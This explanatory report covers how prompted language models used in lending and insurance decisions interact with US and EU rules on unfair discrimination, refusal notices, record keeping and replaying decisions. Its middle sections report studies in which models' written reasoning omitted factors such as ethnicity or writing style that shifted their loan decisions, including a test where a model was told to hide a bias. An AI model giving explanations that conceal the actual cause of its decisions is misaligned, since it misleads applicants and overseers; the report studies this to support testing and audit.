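Blier-Wong and Kusmenko caution that their work is "not a demographic fairness study". They added invented labels to the same policyholders and had no data on claims by race. Both race labels increased the predictions, "White" more than "Black", and the two irrelevant lines increased them even more, most likely because the system reacts to any line that was absent when the formula was fitted. If they had tested only "Race: Black", the 12.8% increase would have looked like racial bias.

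The result is still a serious concern for insurers because two drivers with the same risk would pay different premiums if one file contained a stray line. That is unfair discrimination in the insurance sense. The researchers recommend controlled templates that exclude protected characteristics, and tests like this one.

### Colorado's law on external data and algorithms

Colorado goes beyond the traditional test of whether a factor predicts claims. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) bars insurers from using external consumer data, or algorithms and predictive models that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, religion, disability or several other characteristics. Unfair discrimination includes using data or a model that correlates with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, if the outcome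 exceeds what the underlying insurance risk and costs reasonably explain. This resembles disparate impact, though an insurer can defend a difference that matches expected losses.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets out what insurers must do to comply. It at first covered only life insurers, but since October 15, 2025, it has also covered private auto insurers and health benefit plans. It does not apply to home or commercial insurance.

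Within those lines, the regulation applies only if the insurer uses external data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, court records or, for auto insurance, driving data from a device. A prompt that contains only an applicant's medical history would seem to fall outside the regulation, but adding a credit score would bring it in. The regulation does not address information a language model learned in training. If the model infers an applicant's lifestyle from the name of their employer, it has arguably added outside information that the insurer never collected.

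Covered insurers need a system for finding and correcting unfair discrimination by race. They must keep an inventory of their models with version control, explain material changes, and watch for changes in performance. They remain responsible when an outside company supplies the model. When a prompted model makes the decision, an inventory that records the model's version but not the prompt would leave out much of the rule used to decide.

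The regulation also requires insurers to describe the quantitative tests they run under the division's requirements, but the division has not adopted any testing requirements. Its September 2023 draft for life insurance would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race from names and locations, then investigate statistically significant racial gaps of at least five percentage points in approvals or 5% in premiums. A life insurance trade group proposed its own version, which Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) cites.

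The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing these tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but not in later ones. The division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the exemption now covers all three types of insurer until the division adopts testing rules. The ban on unfair discrimination and the other duties still apply, so insurers have to look for racial discrimination without an official threshold.

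### New York's circular letter

New York's guidance covers more prompted decisions because it applies whether or not the insurer uses external data. The state's Department of Financial Services issued it on July 11, 2024, and does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced it. It applies to every type of insurer authorized in the state, but only to underwriting and pricing. The guidance is a circular letter, which explains how the regulator interprets existing law and what it expects of insurers, so it has less legal force than a statute or regulation.

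*NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step assessment. Suppose the home insurer's model gives the 0.9 maintenance factor to 50% of owners in one group and 35% of owners in another with similar houses, and gives everyone else 1.0.

1. The insurer checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similar customers. Average premiums are $912 in the first group and $926.40 in the second, so there is a difference to investigate.
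2. It looks for a legitimate and lawful reason. More roof damage in the second group might be one. If there is no such reason, the insurer must change the system and start again.
3. If there is a reason, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs. For example, it could tell the model to count only listed defects and ignore the inspector's general impressions. If it finds no better method, it repeats the search at least once a year.

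The insurer should test the system for differences between groups before using it, at regular intervals afterward, and after any material change. A new model version or a substantial change to the prompt would probably count. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) lists suggested measures, including the ratio of approval rates between groups and tests of whether a difference could be due to chance. The department's letter doesn't set a passing threshold. Insurers don't have to collect data on customers' race, but they should test for racial differences where they can reasonably estimate race from data they already have.

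The insurer must also be able to explain how the system works and show a logical relationship between its variables and the individual customer's risk. This would be difficult with the Toronto system, because of its compressed numbers, and with a prompt that lets the model judge maintenance by its own standards. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) suggested that the department refer to the NAIC's definition of a "rational explanation", an understandable account of why a variable affects losses. The academy also asked the department to define "unfair" and "unlawful" discrimination, which is reasonable because the traditional insurance test and a comparison between racial groups can give opposite results.

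### The European rule on sex

EU law does not let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even when the statistics support it. A 2004 directive had allowed an exception for accurate data, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in *Test-Achats* (2011). The ban has applied to new contracts since December 21, 2012, and Britain has kept the same rule since leaving the EU.

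Factors that correlate with sex are still allowed if they affect risk in their own right. European Commission guidance from 2012 allows car insurers to use engine size, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not a driver's height or weight. The height line in the Toronto experiment, an irrelevant detail that raises the price, would therefore also be a legal problem in Europe.

A prompt makes this rule easier to break by accident. A conventional formula can't use sex if the insurer leaves that field out, but a language model that reads letters and medical notes may infer it from a first name, a pronoun or a pregnancy. The experiments on fairness instructions suggest that extracting the permitted facts and pricing only from those is safer than telling the model to ignore sex.

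### Has a regulator ruled on a prompt?

No regulator appears to have publicly accepted or rejected a rating rule written as a prompt. Regulators have made clear, however, that existing law applies. The Connecticut Insurance Department, for instance, reminds insurers using AI in *Bulletin MC 25* to comply with the state's laws on rates and rating rules. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that a newer proposal in the state would require continuing tests of AI in both areas and a way to halt unauthorized AI actions.

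The lack of a public ruling is weak evidence that no insurer has tried, because much of the review happens in private. Minutes from an NAIC task force list five closed meetings on rate filing issues between April and July. The NAIC also has a team that helps states review pricing models under confidentiality agreements, but each state makes the final decision. *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* (Perez and Kloese, 2026), written by two members of that team, tested whether generative AI could help review a conventional pricing model. The test concerned regulators' use of a language model, so it does not show that a state would let an insurer price with one.

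A public filing could also contain an example that no one has noticed. Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, describes using language models to search filings for regulators' objections, and a similar search could look for prompts. An insurer that wants an answer before it files a rate application in California can now ask the state's insurance department for a voluntary review, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026).

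## Can a refused applicant be told the real reasons?

If code made the decision, the lender can tell the applicant the real reason, which is the condition the applicant failed. If a prompted model made it, the lender can estimate the reasons by changing details in the file and running the model again. The lender can't just copy the model's written explanation, because it may name a factor that had little to do with the refusal. US lenders must give true reasons in either case.

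### What a lender must put in the letter

CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B on adverse action notices, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If the lender refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones for the refusal, so the lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Small businesses have much the same rights as consumers, but a business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks.

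The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

For scoring models, the commentary describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed and reports the factors on which the applicant lost the most points. The invented scoring model from the first section refused an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 46% and savings that covered 3.9 months of payments. Suppose the people who barely pass have an average ratio of 42% and savings that cover 3.0 months.

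| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who barely pass | Effect on the risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 46% of income | 42% of income | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 worse |
| Savings | 3.9 months | 3.0 months | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 better |

The scoring model refused the applicant because of debt payments, and savings counted in the applicant's favor. The rule engine in the same section refused the same person for debt payments and for savings below six months. A letter citing low savings would be accurate for the rule engine but false for the scoring model. A plausible reason can be wrong because the true reason depends on which system made the decision as well as on the applicant's finances.

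For judgmental systems, which probably include prompts, the commentary requires reasons that relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". When a model decides alone, there is no such person, but the regulation still requires the principal reasons. A lender would have a weak argument that any unfavorable fact the model read can serve as a reason, because a model reads hundreds of facts that make no difference to the result.

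Other parts of the commentary fit prompted decisions better. If an applicant passes a scoring model and a prompted model then refuses, the reasons given must come from the second step. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic denial, the letter must name it. A lender may give "incomplete application" as the reason only if it lacked the information to decide. If a model refused because it couldn't find a bank statement, but the rest of the file was enough for a decision, the lender would have no valid reason to give.

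### What insurers must tell applicants

ECOA's notice rules cover only credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also covers insurers, because it applies to anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit report. The notice it requires must identify the agency that supplied the report and explain how to get a copy and dispute errors. If the firm used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four.

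The factors behind a credit score may explain little about the decision, so the CFPB warns lenders in its commentary that listing them doesn't satisfy ECOA. An insurer whose only disclosure duty comes from FCRA could tell an applicant that a credit report contributed to the decision without giving the other reasons.

A prompt makes it harder to know when FCRA applies. If the file contains a credit report, the insurer can't easily tell whether the model relied on it. It is safer to send the notice whenever the prompt included a credit report and the result was adverse.

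More than a dozen states fill much of the gap with laws based on an NAIC model act on insurance information. California's version is typical. After an adverse underwriting decision, which includes a refusal and some higher prices, the insurer must give specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to request them. An applicant who asks in time can also get the items of personal information behind the reasons, with some exceptions. This goes further than Regulation B. If a model misread a blood pressure reading in a medical report, the refused applicant could see the wrong figure and correct it, which would not be possible with a letter that said only "medical history".

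### Do the CFPB's circulars on algorithms still stand?

A refused applicant cannot be told the real reasons. The CFPB issued two circulars on how lenders' duties to explain refusals apply to complex models, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) told lenders that they could not use an algorithm if its complexity stopped them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model was no defense. A note added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

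CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) covered the checklist of sample reasons that many lenders use. A lender could not tick the closest reason on the list if the real one was missing. In the circular's example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, writing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender thought the profession mattered because of future income. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped.

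According to the National Consumer Law Center's reference page *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB did not dispute the content of these circulars or the 65 other documents in the notice withdrawing them. The agency cited its general policy of not issuing guidance. The circulars had also never imposed duties of their own, since they stated how the agency interpreted existing law.

A lender's duty to explain a refusal comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B and the official commentary, and the 2026 change on disparate impact left the notice rules in place. The main conclusion of the 2022 circular follows almost directly from these rules, because neither the statute nor the regulation makes an exception for complicated technology. Under the commentary on the sample forms, a lender still cannot just pick the closest listed reason. The withdrawal of the guidance matters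 more for how much detail a letter needs. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is detailed enough, although the regulation still requires "specific" reasons and a court would have to give that word some meaning. State authorities can also act on vague letters, and a Massachusetts settlement with a lender partly concerned its notices.

### Explanation rights in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. A firm may use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

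Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have strengthened these rights. In one, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a lender had refused a woman credit after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, but the CJEU held that the score itself counted as an automated decision because a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

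The ruling matters for firms that use a model only to recommend. If underwriters nearly always follow the recommendation, a court could treat it as the decision, at least where it comes from an outside company, as SCHUFA's score did. The German court that referred the case had pointed out that if the score didn't count as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender could give none because it didn't know how the score worked.

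The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came in February 2025. As the CJEU describes it, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that she was entitled to a plain-language explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. If the company considered part of the explanation a trade secret, it had to show that part to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

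A lender that uses a prompted model would not meet this duty by handing over the prompt, even though the prompt is readable. The prompt contains the instructions the model received, while the Court's test concerns what was done with the customer's data. If the model interpreted "savings" more strictly for her than for the next customer, the prompt would not show it.

The newest right comes from the 2023 consumer credit directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026. According to the European Parliament, borrowers can request human intervention whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. This is broader than the GDPR's rule because it applies even when the software doesn't act alone. Guillem Izquierdo's *Los derechos del consumidor* divides the right into a clear explanation, a chance for consumers to express their point of view, and a review of both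 the assessment and the outcome. Austria implemented the directive through a new consumer credit act, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by the country's retail association, Handelsverband. In Germany, Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* tells consumers that the new law also covers small loans and "buy now, pay later".

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a firm relies on a high-risk system for a decision that harms them. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The firm must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final choice. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the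 main rules on high-risk systems, so its practical effect is uncertain for now.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the applicant can learn |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | US credit | The specific principal reasons |
| FCRA | US credit and insurance, if a consumer report played a part | Who supplied the report, and any credit score with its key factors |
| State insurance information laws | Insurance, in some states | The specific reasons and the facts behind them |
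| GDPR | Significant decisions by software alone | How the firm used their data to reach the result |
| EU consumer credit directive | Consumer credit, if the assessment is partly automated | An explanation, with a human review on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Credit, and life and health insurance | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

British law also gives people information about significant automated decisions and a way to contest them with a human reviewer, but the two EU rulings don't bind British courts.

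### Why a model's own explanation can omit the cause

These rights do little for the applicant if the explanation is wrong. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the decision. Language models write explanations that sound right, but nothing in how they work guarantees that those explanations are faithful.

When a model first answers "refuse" and then gives a reason, it produces the reason as it produces any text, by choosing likely words given the file and the answer it has already written. If a refused file shows high debts, "debt payments are too high" is a likely continuation whether or not the debts had much effect on the answer. The problem is worse if the lender uses a second model to write the letter, because that model has to guess the first model's reasons from only the file and the result.

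Lenders can instead have the model reason first and decide afterward. The reasoning then becomes part of the text that leads to the answer, so it does influence the decision. But something else may have influenced the reasoning:

1. A detail in the file, such as the applicant's religion or writing style, makes a harsher description of the credit score slightly more likely.
2. The model writes that the score is a serious concern.
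3. Having written this, it is more likely to refuse.
4. The reasoning mentions the credit score and never the detail that tipped it.

Every step in the written argument can be sensible, and an underwriter who reads only this file cannot see the problem. To see it, the underwriter would have to compare the file with an otherwise identical one in which the model called the same score acceptable.

### Testing what models leave out

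Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, made this comparison with seven models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They also tested decisions on hiring and university admission. The models, all since superseded, were two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. For the loan decisions, each model acted as a loan officer and wrote out its reasoning before approving or rejecting an application.

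The researchers did not decide in advance which factors to test. Their method

1. sorts the applications into ten groups and shows three from each to another language model, which suggests details that might sway a decision;
2. writes two versions of each application, one with the detail and one with it removed or reversed, and discards details that can't be changed cleanly;
3. has the tested model decide both versions;
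4. takes the pairs with different decisions and checks whether the reasoning cited the detail;
5. reports the detail if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would allow and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of those pairs.

A detail counted as cited even if the model mentioned it only to dismiss it, for example by writing that religion was not a factor. Simply repeating the detail from the application did not count.

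Every model had at least one such unmentioned factor in the loan task. These are four of the clearest results:

| Version the model favored | Model | Approval rate higher by | Cited when the decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Formal writing | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
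| Flawless English | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

Five models also favored women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. All the racial effects across the three tasks favored minorities, whereas in the 2024 mortgage experiment GPT-4 Turbo treated Black applicants worse. Whichever group a model favors, some refusal letters would be inaccurate because the stated reason would leave out part of the cause.

One of the published pairs shows how convincing the reasons can be. A janitor with a credit score of 567 reported an income of $156,564 and asked for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, citing an implausible income for a janitor and possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved him and described the same income as strong. A letter based on the rejection would have said that the income didn't fit the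 occupation, a reason many human underwriters would also have given.

In another pair, Gemma 3 12B rejected a dental hygienist whose application was full of grammatical errors. The stated reason was that her credit score of 584 was "too low to approve", but the model approved her with the same score when the English was flawless. If she were told that her score was the problem, she might spend a year trying to raise it.

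### How strong is this evidence?

The averages are more reliable than the individual cases, because each model decided each version only once and decisions can change between identical runs. The published figures for ethnicity imply that about 150 of the 1,490 pairs got different decisions, with roughly 120 favoring the minority version and 30 the majority one. That imbalance is far too large to be chance, but nobody can be sure that ethnicity changed the janitor's result.

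Some versions may also differ in more than the intended detail. In the printed excerpts about a vacation loan, the casual version mentions having "some great times", while the formal one mentions recharging with family, so the model could have been responding to the mention of family. The researchers used another model to screen for such problems, and it removed 42% of the suggested details, but they acknowledge that some flawed versions probably got through.

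The researchers tested the method by secretly instructing Gemma 3 27B to favor certain applicants and hide it. The method caught 85% of these hidden biases and always got their direction right. A language model judged whether a detail had been cited, and it agreed with human judges on 84% of a sample. When it was wrong, it tended to count uncited details as cited, so the method is more likely to miss an omission than to report a false one.

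Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned factors. Of the 30 unmentioned factors found in the other six models across the three tasks, the test ruled out 27 for Grok, 17 because they had no significant effect on its decisions and 10 because it mentioned them. In loan decisions it called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts such a remark as a mention and checks no further, so neither the remark nor the test result can show a lender that the details were irrelevant.

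Training a model to reason at length does not seem to stop it from leaving factors out of its explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model of the same family and found the same number of unmentioned factors in their loan decisions. In 2025, Arcuschin and a different team found that models sometimes write coherent arguments for inconsistent answers, such as answering yes to two opposite questions. Mayne and colleagues (2025) found that models can't reliably name the smallest change that would alter their own decisions, so a lender can't learn much by asking one what an applicant would need for approval.

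Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can't solve a hard enough problem without working through it in text. This is a reason to trust written reasoning more, and it makes the reasoning useful for finding a wrong sum or a misread clause. But the reasoning can still be incomplete, especially in lending, where most files contain something that would justify either approval or refusal.

The effects here were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, so for most refused applicants the stated reason may well have been the main one. They matter most to borderline applicants, for whom a small effect can change the decision. The published arguments also depend on what the models treat as a low score, which a lender's written limits would constrain. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a lender's real prompt.

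### Changing one factor at a time

A lender can look for the cause of a refusal without asking the model to explain it. The lender changes one factor in the refused file to an acceptable value, runs the new version through the model many times and sees how much the approval rate rises. It then restores that factor and changes the next.

Suppose a prompted model refused the applicant with $5,000 of monthly income, $2,300 of debt payments and $9,000 of savings. The applicant also started a job two months ago, and the file includes a letter with spelling mistakes. The lender runs each version 200 times with some randomness in the model's choice of words.

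| Change to the file | Approvals in 200 runs | Approval rate | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10% | |
| Savings raised to $13,800, six months of payments | 150 | 75% | 65 points |
| Debt payments cut to $2,150, 43% of income | 130 | 65% | 55 points |
| Job started two years earlier | 44 | 22% | 12 points |
| Spelling corrected | 36 | 18% | 8 points |
| Different first name | 24 | 12% | 2 points |

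The letter should give savings and debt payments as the principal reasons. The new job probably played a smaller part. If changing the name had raised approvals by 30 points, the lender would have a discrimination problem, and explaining the refusal would not fix it.

The lender can use the same method to check the model's written reasons with little extra work. If the model's explanation was "recent change of employment", the lender can test that claim alone. A rise of 12 points, compared with 65 for savings, shows that the explanation included a minor factor and left out the main one.

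This approach fits European law well. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the United States, the approach resembles the comparisons that the commentary allows for scoring models. But Regulation B doesn't mention this approach for judgmental systems, so a lender would have to show that the results accurately describe what its prompt does.

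It would be especially useful for decision models, which give no reasons. Their probabilities could replace many of the repeated runs, since a fall in the probability of "refuse" from 0.81 to 0.40 is informative by itself. Small changes would still need repeated runs, because the probabilities vary somewhat between identical requests.

### Where the method breaks down

Noise can easily change the order of the smaller factors. For a difference between two approval rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured over n runs, the margin of error is about

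```
1.96 × √( p₁(1 - p₁)/n + p₂(1 - p₂)/n )
```

The margin of error for the corrected spelling is 6.8 points on a rise of 8, so the effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The 2-point rise for the name is too small to distinguish from zero. Savings lead debt payments by 10 points with a margin of about 9, so even the order of the top two is barely certain. Testing the six versions in the table already takes 1,200 runs for a single refusal, or 200 per version. With only 20 runs per version, the margin for spelling would be about 21 points.

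Noise also makes some refusals hard to explain, however many times the model is run. Suppose the model approves an applicant in 60% of runs but refuses them this time. The file has weaknesses, and fixing them would raise the approval rate, but chance is the reason this run ended in refusal rather than the more frequent approval. Regulation B has no reason code for chance, and it is better to send such files to a person before refusing anyone than to look for a suitable phrase afterward.

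Factors that apply together cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the prompt also says to refuse anyone with an unpaid court judgment, and the applicant has both an unpaid judgment and excessive debts.

| Version | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Original file | 0% |
| Judgment removed | 0% |
| Debts reduced | 0% |
| Both changed | 96% |

Changing one factor at a time would suggest that neither matters, because the other still forces a refusal. In fact both are good reasons. One remedy is to calculate each factor's average contribution over every order in which the lender could make the changes, known as its Shapley value. If the judgment goes first, it adds nothing and the debts add 96 points. In the other order, the judgment adds the 96. Each therefore gets

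```
(0 + 96) / 2 = 48 points
```

The number of versions of the file doubles with each added factor, so 12 factors give 2¹² = 4,096 versions, or 819,200 runs at 200 per version. Testing only single factors and pairs takes 79 versions, including the original, and 15,800 runs. That would find this problem but miss one in which three separate grounds each force a refusal.

The first example has the opposite pattern. Fixing savings alone raises the approval rate by 65 points and fixing debts alone raises it by 55, although the rate could rise by only 90 in total. Under the lender's rule, fixing either one is enough. The letter can list both, but an applicant might wrongly conclude that both have to change.

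The choice of an "acceptable value" affects the ranking too. If the lender had set debt payments to 20% of income, they might have ranked above savings. The lender should fix these values in advance for all applicants, so that it can't pick ones that produce a convenient answer. The average among people who barely pass, as in the commentary's method for scoring models, would be a sensible choice.

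Each change must also leave the file believable. If the form now lists savings of $13,800 but the bank statement still shows $9,000, the model may refuse the application because the figures conflict. Finally, the lender can only test factors it has thought of. Few lenders would have thought to test informal writing, which is a good reason to use another model to generate candidate factors, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

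### Don't human underwriters rationalize too?

An underwriter may dislike an application for reasons they barely notice and then cite a more respectable one from the file. The law has tolerated this for decades. Under the commentary on judgmental systems, the stated reasons depend on which factors the underwriter reviewed, and nobody tests whether those factors caused the decision. It would be odd to hold a model to a standard of causal proof that no person could meet.

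That reply is a good objection to demanding perfect explanations, but a weaker excuse for a lender that never checks its letters. A model can judge the same file 200 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which an underwriter can't do, so a lender has a practical way to find out whether its letters are accurate. One underwriter may approve an applicant another would reject, while a lender's single prompt can push every borderline applicant in the same direction. An underwriter can at least explain what they meant when asked, though the explanation may be another rationalization.

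Under Regulation B, giving an applicant a false reason is a violation whether a person or a model produced it, so comparing models with people doesn't settle whether a particular refusal letter is lawful. The comparison matters more when a firm is choosing between a model and a person.

A firm has a third choice, which is to let code decide. In the hybrid design described earlier, the model extracts the income, payments and savings, and a rule engine applies the limits. The reasons then come directly from the conditions that failed:

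```
reasons = []
if ratio > 0.43 and months < 6:
    reasons.append("debt payments too high for income")
    reasons.append("savings too low for debt payments")
```

These reasons accurately describe the rule and take no extra work to produce. They can still be wrong about the applicant if a figure is misread, such as $9,000 read as $900. Regulation B doesn't require the letter to include the figure, but a lender could add a line such as "savings counted: $900". The applicant would then see the mistake at once, which most letters from human underwriters don't allow.

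## Can an examiner reconstruct a decision months later?

An examiner can find out what happened if the firm kept a complete record. Rerunning the decision is harder and often impossible, because the provider may have retired the model version that made it. A successful rerun also would not show that the decision was sound.

Suppose a prompted model refused the applicant from the first section in March, after counting $9,000 of savings. An examiner who opens the file in November might want any of these:

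- a record of what happened, including what the model read, what it answered and what staff did with the answer;
- a replay, which means running the case again with the same inputs, prompt and model version to see whether the refusal recurs;
- evidence that the system was sound in March, such as test results on how well it read savings and whether it treated groups alike.

With a complete log of the decision, the examiner could compare the $9,000 with the bank statement. The log would not show whether a second run would have counted the parent's gift, or whether the model was refusing nearly every applicant that week.

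Regulation B doesn't require lenders to be able to replay a decision, and nobody could replay a human underwriter's decision either. When a replay becomes impossible, the main loss is the ability to test the stated reasons by changing one factor at a time. Asking a current model why the applicant was refused is no substitute. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI programming tools, distinguishes replaying a decision from inventing a rationale afterward. A lender should therefore test its reasons when it refuses someone, and keep the results.

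### What the firm has to keep

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version, prompt template and settings the assistant was using, and who approved them. In many firms, that information is scattered across test records, configuration files and emails.

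For a prompted decision, the file should contain at least the following.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The full prompt as sent, with the applicant's documents | The template alone does not show what the model read |
| Any retrieved passages | The same search may return different passages after the manual changes |
| The exact model version | A general name can point to a different model later |
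| The settings actually sent | They affect how much answers vary |
| The raw output | Other software may alter it before anyone sees it |
| Any later processing | Code may have turned an unclear answer into "refer" |
| Any human change, with the person, time and reason | It shows who made the final decision |

Logs can be wrong even when every field is filled in. In his study of replaying financial agents, Khatchadourian found that the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Claude models, although the software had never sent that setting. When the software couldn't find an allowed decision in a model's answer, it entered a default such as "investigate", and the logs don't show which entries were defaults. The software had also rewritten some logs and left the results of the models' lookups blank.

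Missing entries are hard to notice when the same ones are missing every time. In a later experiment, Khatchadourian recorded 48 runs of simple accounting tasks and then deleted either the first lookup or all lookups from each record. Records of repeated runs still matched perfectly, and a format check accepted them all. Checking for required lookups exposed the deletions in only half of the runs, because the other half didn't require any lookups. Comparing each record with a second one, made by the software that performed the lookups, exposed every deletion.

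A replay should compare more than the final answer, as the same paper shows. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 were about 95% consistent in their decisions, but they repeated their full sequence of lookups, including search terms and results, in only 45% to 52% of runs. In one case, Sonnet reached the same decision in three runs, although its search in one run missed a record of 50 earlier cases that it found in the other two. A lender's replay could likewise repeat a refusal but rely on a different bank statement.

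Firms also need to protect the log from later editing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites the rule for US broker-dealers, which must either store records where nobody can overwrite them or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original of any altered record. None of the studies it covers recorded all five things it lists as necessary to reconstruct a decision: dated inputs, reasoning, the link between intention and order, model version and settings, and human involvement.

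### Records must outlast many models

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender must keep a consumer's application and "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application" for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. The period for business credit is generally 12 months. It can be as short as 60 days for a business with revenue above $1 million, unless the business asks in writing for the reasons for the decision or for the records to be kept. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the file until the matter ends.

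The rule doesn't mention prompts or model versions. A prompt seems to fit the quoted phrase, but a lender could point out that the rule expressly requires it to keep selection criteria only for prescreened offers, not for ordinary applications. That would be a poor reason to delete a small text file that may be the lender's best evidence. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so even keeping the prompt for 25 months may not be long enough for the lender's own defense.

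CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* lets a lender keep only the items entered into its system if it decides mechanically from those items alone. A lender that put the whole file into the prompt would still have to keep the whole file. The comment also doesn't require a paper copy if the lender can regenerate the information promptly. Rerunning a model shouldn't count as regenerating a refusal letter, because the new letter may give different reasons.

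The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Hatzesberger and Nonneman note that these systems may include those that price life and health insurance. A life policy can last for decades, so an insurer that deleted its logs after six months could have little evidence in a later dispute over the original price.

Providers shut down many model versions while the lender must still keep the file. These dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page. The last three shutdowns have not happened yet.

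| Model version | Date in its name | Retirement | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o mini | July 18, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 30 months |

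A model's long availability helps only with decisions made early in that period. Suppose a lender used Claude Opus 4.1 to refuse a consumer's application on June 5, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model's retirement. The lender must keep the file until July 2028, but it could rerun the decision on that model for only 61 days.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for general models, though its page lists only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4.1. Some cloud platforms set their own retirement dates. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic is preserving its retired models and hopes to make them public again, but it has given no date.

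A replay can also fail while the model is still available. The version of Anthropic's programming interface dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on November 30, 2026, so a lender that kept the only copy of its decision prompt there would have had to move it or lose it.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

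The "verifiability gap" is Han's term for the difference between the proof a decision requires and the proof a firm can still produce. To show where the gap comes from, he separates several measures that firms might report as one.

| Measure | What Han calculates |
|---|---|
| Outcome reproducibility | The average share of runs that give a case's most common decision |
| Exact trace reproducibility | The share of cases in which every run produces identical text at every step |
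| Historical reproducibility | The share of cases in which today's system gives the past decision |

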